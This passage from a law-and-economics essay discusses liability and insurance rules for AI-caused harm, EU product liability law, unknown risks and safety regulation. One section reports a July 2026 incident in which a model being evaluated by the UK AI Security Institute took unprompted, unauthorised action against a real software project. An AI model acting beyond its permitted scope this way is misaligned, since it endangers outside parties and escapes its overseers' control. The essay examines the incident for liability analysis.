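| Guerra and colleagues | A negligent operator or victim, otherwise the manufacturer | Courts can observe the care of operators and victims |
| Obidzinski and Oytana, no bias | The user | Users know how accurate the AI is |
| Obidzinski and Oytana, with bias | Sometimes the user and the manufacturer together | Users overestimate its accuracy |
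| De Chiara and colleagues | The developer, unless checking by the expert is critical | Users cannot see the developer's investment |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether the user alone should pay, and it comes from different assumptions about what the buyer knows. If buyers are well informed, the manufacturer bears the cost of accidents through the price, so the law need not hold it liable. That assumption seems optimistic for a hospital buying complex software, and more so for an individual doctor with a subscription. Guerra and colleagues differ from the other two groups in what they assume the court knows. Their rule suits a robot cart with maintenance records and logged alerts better than it suits a doctor who glanced at a prediction and agreed with it.

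### Who can bear the loss

The party that can prevent an accident most cheaply may be badly placed to bear the loss. Visscher and colleagues treat the ability to bear losses as a separate factor in the choice of rule. This factor favours strict liability if the injurer is a firm that can pass the cost on in its prices. Under negligence, the victim of a careful injurer has to rely on personal insurance. Franzoni (2025) argues in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* that victims' limited access to affordable insurance is a reason for higher damages under strict liability.

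The nurse is clearly the worst of the three parties at spreading a loss caused by the robot cart. Whether the producer or the hospital is better at it depends on their size. A young software company may be the least-cost avoider but have almost no money, while the hospital has a large budget and thousands of patients. The producer may also face many losses at once, because a bad update can affect every cart on the same day, whereas a wet floor affects only one hospital. This makes the producer's risk harder to spread through prices or insurance.

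An injurer who cannot pay for all the harm they cause also has weaker incentives to take care, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a delivery company faces a 1% risk of causing a loss of 1,000,000, and a precaution that costs 2,000 would halve that risk, reducing expected harm by 5,000. The company cannot lose more than its assets of 100,000, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments by only 500, and the company would skip it. Under strict liability, it would need assets of 400,000 for the precaution to pay for itself.

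Visscher and colleagues argue that insolvency does less damage under negligence than under strict liability, because incentives weaken only once the injurer's assets fall below the cost of care. That is too optimistic when accidents are rare. A negligent company with 100,000 faces a 1% chance of losing it all, an expected cost of 1,000, so it will not spend 2,000 on the precaution. In the textbook model it needs assets of 200,000 before it will do so, which is less than the 400,000 needed under strict liability but far above the cost of care. Visscher and colleagues add in a footnote that the two rules have the same effect if a negligent injurer pays only for accidents that due care would have prevented. The company would then need 400,000 under negligence too.

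Visscher and colleagues mention firms that deliberately create the insolvency problem by putting a risky activity into a separate legal entity, and a robot fleet would be easy to separate in this way. They still prefer strict liability for products and services that endanger health, and suggest dealing with insolvency by other means, such as compulsory liability insurance.

Insurance restores the incentive only if the premium depends on the precaution. With full cover, the delivery company's premium would have to be at least 10,000 without the precaution and 5,000 with it, so a company that could prove it had taken the precaution would spend the 2,000 to get the lower premium. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company took the precaution, the company pays the same premium either way. The victim then receives compensation, but the accident is as likely as before. An insurer may find an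 AI system as hard to inspect as a court does.

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, would make insurance compulsory only for activities that could cause serious damage and leave the liable party insolvent as a result. They use the example of a robot waiter that collapses in an expensive restaurant. If it ruins the carpet and the food, the owner bears the loss and may well be able to afford it. If it burns a guest, the owner may be liable for much more. Even then, an owner with reasonable assets might sensibly insure only against losses above, say, €100,000.

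Under these conditions, requiring insurance for every AI system would be too broad. A large hospital with slow carts could itself pay damages for a broken hip, while a small company with heavy delivery vehicles probably could not pay damages for a death. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal to make insurance mandatory for operators of high-risk systems fits them better, but it would also cover a rich operator of a dangerous system, which meets only one of the two conditions. Faure and Li also want evidence that insurers can offer the cover, because if no insurer sold it, a duty to insure would in effect ban operators from using the system.

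### EU law in December 2026

The EU has focused on the producer. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and anyone who develops an AI system commercially counts as its manufacturer. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by updates they control.

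The victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer's liability to the victim can be reduced because the victim was careless, but not because a third party, such as the hospital, contributed to the accident.

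Producer liability under the directive is narrower than manufacturer residual liability. If a cart meets the directive's safety standard but still hits a visitor, its producer owes nothing under the directive, whereas Guerra and colleagues would make the producer pay. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

National law still mostly governs operators' liability. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, with duties to disclose evidence and a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's behaviour. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and has since withdrawn it. In the Netherlands, a visitor could therefore sue the hospital for negligence or under the rules on defective things, but the outcome for the same cart may differ in another country.

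Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, had warned that withdrawing the proposal would lead to such differences. Bertolini thought adopting it unchanged would have been even worse, and preferred to replace it with strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A single operator, which controls the system and benefits economically from it, would pay the victim and could then recover money from others along the chain. The victim would not have to find out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the hospital had made the mistake.

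The economic models support this only in part. If operators know what they are buying, or can easily recover their losses from the producer, it does not matter much that they pay first. But a hospital that wants its money back from a software company may have to prove the same obscure defect that the visitor could not prove. If the hospital fails, the company has less reason to make the next version safer.

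Bertolini worries less about this because he sees no evidence that product liability has increased investment in safety, and thinks safety legislation and reputation have more effect. The American patent studies give some reason to disagree, since they found that liability can affect which technologies firms develop. But Bertolini's case rests mainly on compensation, predictability and lower legal costs, and on those grounds holding a single operator liable has clear advantages. A visitor who broke a hip even though the cart had no defect and the hospital had been careful would get nothing under the directive and ordinary negligence. Under operator liability, the visitor would be fully compensated if the law classed the cart as high-risk.

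## Unknown risks and the role of safety regulation

The accidents discussed so far came from known risks, such as a wet corridor or a worn brake. An AI system can also fail in a way that nobody expected. Liability makes people weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents, which they cannot do for a harm they don't know about. In *Liability for Unknown Risks*, Faure and colleagues conclude that this problem brings tort law close to its limits.

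A risk may be unknown only to the injurer, or unknown to science as well. Suppose the hospital's robot carts mistake glass doors for open space, and researchers have already published this but the hospital has missed it. Whether to excuse the hospital depends on how much time and money it would have needed to find out. Reading a safety notice takes ten minutes, while following all the research on machine vision would take a full-time engineer. Faure and colleagues would therefore excuse some injurers for not knowing about risks that were already known to science. They would expect others, especially manufacturers with their own data, to know about risks that were not.

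If nobody knew about the glass doors, it is less clear that liability can affect how much care a firm takes. The German law-and-economics scholars Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott argue that it cannot, because nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger. Calabresi and Alvin Klevorick argue that it can, if courts judge the firm by what people know at the time of the trial. A firm that expects to be judged this way may take too much care, because a little more might free it from liability altogether, or it may take too little. Robots provide some support for the view that liability can affect care, because a low top speed reduces the harm from many malfunctions, including ones that nobody has imagined.

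Schäfer and Ott reason similarly about activity levels. A firm cannot work out the right number of trips without an estimate of the risk. Fear of liability may also drive it out of the market, and society then loses the benefits of its product. Judging negligence by the knowledge available at the time avoids this, because a careful firm pays nothing for unknown risks. Strict liability makes the firm pay, which may drive it out but also gives it a reason to investigate the risks.

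### Whether liability makes firms investigate

An invented example, with amounts in thousands of euros, shows when researching an unknown risk is worthwhile. A producer thinks there is a 10% chance that the new vision software in its carts has a hidden flaw. The flaw would cause expected harm of 100, and a redesign costing 20 would reduce this to 10. A study costing 5 would show whether the flaw exists. Redesigning the carts without the study would be wasteful, because it costs 20 and prevents only 9 of harm on average. The study is worthwhile because it lowers the expected cost to society from 10 to 8. That 8 consists of 5 for the study and 3 for the 10% chance of spending 20 on the redesign and still suffering harm of 10.

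| Liability rule | Firm's expected cost without the study | Firm's expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10 | 8 |
| Negligence, judged by what the firm knew | 0 | 7 |
| Negligence, judged by what it should have known | 10 | 7 |

Under strict liability the firm bears the same costs as society, so it does the study. Under negligence, it does the study only if the court considers what it should have known. If the court considers only what the firm actually knew, the firm is better off not knowing, because bad results would oblige it to pay for a redesign. Faure and colleagues, who take this argument from a 1992 article by Shavell, therefore want negligence to include a duty to gather information when it is worth the cost. If the study cost 8, the total cost would be 11 with it and 10 without it, so a court should not find the firm negligent for skipping it.

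The example favours liability by assuming that the producer already has a 10% figure to work with. A firm that suspects nothing has no reason to pay for this particular study, although the prospect of liability may still lead it to test more broadly. A firm might also hide evidence of greater danger if it is judged by what it knew, a point Faure and colleagues cite from Omri Ben-Shahar. This is a serious problem for AI, since much of the evidence about a model's failures comes from its developer's own tests.

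### The development risk defence

The development risk defence frees a producer from liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The EU's 1985 directive included the defence but let member states remove it. Faure and colleagues report that only Luxembourg and Finland removed it completely, while Spain removed it for food and medicines and France for products derived from the human body.

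They would accept the defence only if discovering the risk would have cost more than the discovery was worth. In the example, the defence should fail if the study cost 5 and succeed if it cost 8. A producer could not rely on the defence just because no scientist had yet described the flaw, since producers are often the first to see signs of one.

In *‘Smart instrument mixes’ voor de aanpak van legale maar gezondheid bedreigende producten*, a study of legal products that endanger health, the same three authors give a reason to keep the defence. If discovering a risk makes producers liable for it, they may avoid research or conceal the results. This argument is weaker under strict liability, where the firm pays for the harm whether it investigates or not. Producers can still conceal risks under either rule, and Faure and colleagues suggest offering partial immunity to those that report new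 risks to the regulator.

The revised EU directive keeps the defence, but the defence now also depends on what became discoverable while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. A producer that keeps updating its carts therefore cannot rely only on what was scientifically known on the day of the sale. Member states can still exclude the defence, but new exclusions must be limited to specific categories of products and serve a public interest.

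Removing the defence could keep good products off the market. Even if a new product is safer, a firm may prefer the familiar risks of the old one. American manufacturers would not sell a swine flu vaccine until the federal government agreed to be the sole defendant in any lawsuits. Faure and colleagues conclude that the law should be more cautious about imposing liability for unknown risks when a product serves an important purpose. By that reasoning, the defence is easier to justify for an AI system that detects cancer than for a delivery robot.

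### What insurers can do

Insurers need some idea of how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. They can charge extra for uncertainty. They also often cover unknown risks without realising it, because many firms buy general liability policies. Faure and colleagues suggest that potential victims insure themselves, since the victims' insurers would not have to predict how a court will judge the injurer.

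Firms can also agree to share each other's losses after an accident, as operators do for nuclear risks and marine pollution. They do not need to know the probability of an accident, only roughly how much each contributes to the risk. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but it would work less well if their systems shared a component, because one flaw could then cause losses for all of them at once.

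A change in the law can be harder to insure than a new scientific discovery. If courts extend liability to past conduct, insurers have collected no premiums to cover it and had no chance to demand precautions. Faure and colleagues mention asbestos and the drug DES as cases in which firms and insurers were said to have had no warning. The revised EU directive largely avoids this problem by applying only to newer products.

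### When to regulate instead

Safety regulation sets requirements before any harm occurs. In 1984 Shavell proposed four criteria for choosing between regulation and liability: who has the best information, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. With Faure and Weber, Visscher has applied these criteria to lawful products and services that endanger health. He has also applied them to unsuitable medical devices in *Een rechtseconomische visie op regulering van en aansprakelijkheid voor ongeschikte medische hulpzaken*, which he wrote alone after a congress on the subject on 29 November 2019.

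Regulation has an information advantage when research is expensive and many firms need the same answer. A regulator can do the research once, whereas each firm might wait for a competitor to pay for it. Visscher points out that an individual doctor may rarely or never see an implant fail. A national register, such as the Dutch one for orthopaedic implants, can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would notice. Large multinationals may still know more than the government.

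Limited assets are another reason for regulation, because an official can withhold a licence from a firm that could never pay damages. Fines can also be smaller than damages and still deter. Visscher borrows an example from Shavell in which someone gains €50 by breaking a safety rule. The breach causes harm in 20% of cases. The chance of being caught is 30%, as is the chance of being held liable if harm occurs. A fine of about €167 is enough to deter the breach, because 30% of €167 is €50. Damages would have to be about €833, because the person pays them only if harm occurs.

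Victims may not sue because their individual losses are small, or because they cannot prove who caused them. Illness from an unhealthy product may appear years later, after the producer has disappeared. Only the fourth criterion, cost, clearly favours liability, because courts act when someone brings a claim, while inspectors also have to visit firms that follow the rules. Visscher concludes in both articles that regulation should come first.

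Visscher does not think safety regulation is enough. Regulators depend on the industry for information, their rules go out of date, and firms lobby to weaken them. Visscher and colleagues add that a government that taxes a harmful product may be reluctant to discourage its use. Faure and colleagues cite research showing that the Dutch asbestos industry delayed regulation for years. Complying with regulation should therefore not protect a firm from liability. The rules set a minimum, and a court can require more if they are outdated or do not fit the case.

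Visscher prefers strict liability to negligence as the supplement to regulation of medical devices. The manufacturer would pay for harm from a defective device, and the doctor or hospital for harm from using a sound one wrongly. Manufacturers, doctors and hospitals probably know more than the patient or the judge, and strict liability avoids the excessive care that a vague legal standard can encourage. If lobbying prevents strict liability, negligence becomes more important, because a judge can still set a higher standard than the regulator did. For hospitals, however, Visscher's 2026 article with Faure on scarce healthcare resources favours negligence with a reversed burden of proof.

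Regulation is weaker against unknown risks because a regulator is good at spreading existing knowledge, but the firms that build a product are more likely to discover something new about it. Faure and colleagues therefore recommend combining regulation, which spreads what is known, with liability, which gives firms a reason to find out more. The combination also limits the damage from a mistake that would otherwise affect every firm following the regulator's rules.

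### Applying the criteria to AI

None of these articles applies the criteria to AI, and the criteria do not favor regulation for every AI system. A large developer probably knows its own model better than any regulator. The hospitals and delivery firms that use the model know much less, and a regulator that collected reports from all of them could learn more about how the model fails in practice. The developer may be able to pay for many separate injuries, but perhaps not for a failure that affects all its customers on the same day. Someone injured by a cart knows what hit them, but a rejected loan applicant may never learn that software made the decision. Inspecting every AI system before release would be expensive, and the rules could be out of date by the next model.

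Liability can therefore do much to prevent harm from a slow cart owned by a large hospital. Regulation should come first where the harm could be enormous, or where it is so widespread or hard to trace that few victims would sue. Wendehorst, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, warns against using the same list of high-risk systems for regulation and strict liability. A small robot vacuum cleaner might need an independent safety check before sale, but making every business that owns one strictly liable, and requiring insurance, would waste money.

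An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to say whether a risk was foreseeable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating their cybersecurity abilities when one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against a real software project. AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

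AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI, the operator, had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The test was also misconfigured, so the tasks had no apparent solution. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended, needed explicit instructions to avoid such conduct.

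The people who ran the software project could hardly have foreseen any of this. AISI could have foreseen that a model with internet access might act outside the test, even if it did not expect such serious conduct. It was probably the least-cost avoider for this test, since it could have checked the tasks and restricted the model's access. A more restricted test might have revealed less, however. Anthropic did not choose the test conditions, but it was best placed to study and change the model's general tendencies. The risk was thus partly known, since people knew that AI agents could exceed their instructions but not how far this one would go.

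Liability would have done little here even if the conduct had been entirely foreseeable, because there was no harm to compensate. A regulator can respond to a near miss, for example by requiring a report. AISI published its own follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, in October 2026. Other organisations that test AI agents will now find it harder to argue that they could not have known about the risk.

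### Harm to fundamental rights

The economic model of accidents fits injuries such as broken hips fairly well, but it fits discrimination, surveillance and manipulation less well, as the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued in a lecture, COHUBICOL's *AI Liability and the Ideologies of Traditional Law and Economics* (2021). People can often foresee an infringement of rights without being able to measure it. The probabilities and outcomes of self-driving car crashes may be known, but it is harder to say what the harm is when software such as COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, influences whether a prisoner goes free.

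Hildebrandt objects that once people start calculating, they will weigh infringements against the gains from innovation and overlook who gains and who loses. The search for a least-cost avoider has the same problem, because someone first has to decide what counts as a cost. Rights such as privacy also protect the public, so adding up individual losses would miss part of the harm. She prefers a precautionary approach, including court orders to stop infringements and a right for campaign groups to seek such orders.

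Wendehorst objects that most liability rules deal with death, injury and property damage, while risks to rights are much "fuzzier" and harder to define. She does not argue that such harm is impossible to price. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, including for serious immaterial harm that leads to economic loss. Wendehorst points out that a rejected job applicant could then claim lost income even if the software's recommendation was fair and correct. She would tie liability to the breach of a legal duty, or hold a business responsible for its AI as it would be for an employee doing the same task.

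Visscher has not responded to these objections, but his work suggests a reply. He counts non-financial losses as part of welfare, and courts already put amounts on pain, which is no easier to measure than humiliation. If the law puts no amount on an infringement and nothing else deters it, a firm will treat it as free. The economic approach also does not have to rely on damages. When harm is widespread and hard to prove, Shavell's criteria favour regulation, and courts can prohibit a practice without calculating the harm in money. Visscher and colleagues note that such orders also work against firms that could not pay damages. Hildebrandt's preferred remedies are therefore compatible with much of the economic analysis.

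The reply does not settle how strict the rules should be. A regulator still has to decide how much discrimination by recruitment software is worth preventing. If it compares total costs with total benefits, a profitable enough system could justify some discrimination. Visscher's proposal to measure pain in quality-adjusted life years would not help much, because a woman the software rejects because of her sex may suffer no loss of health. A lower total cost also does not make it acceptable for the same group of people to lose every time.
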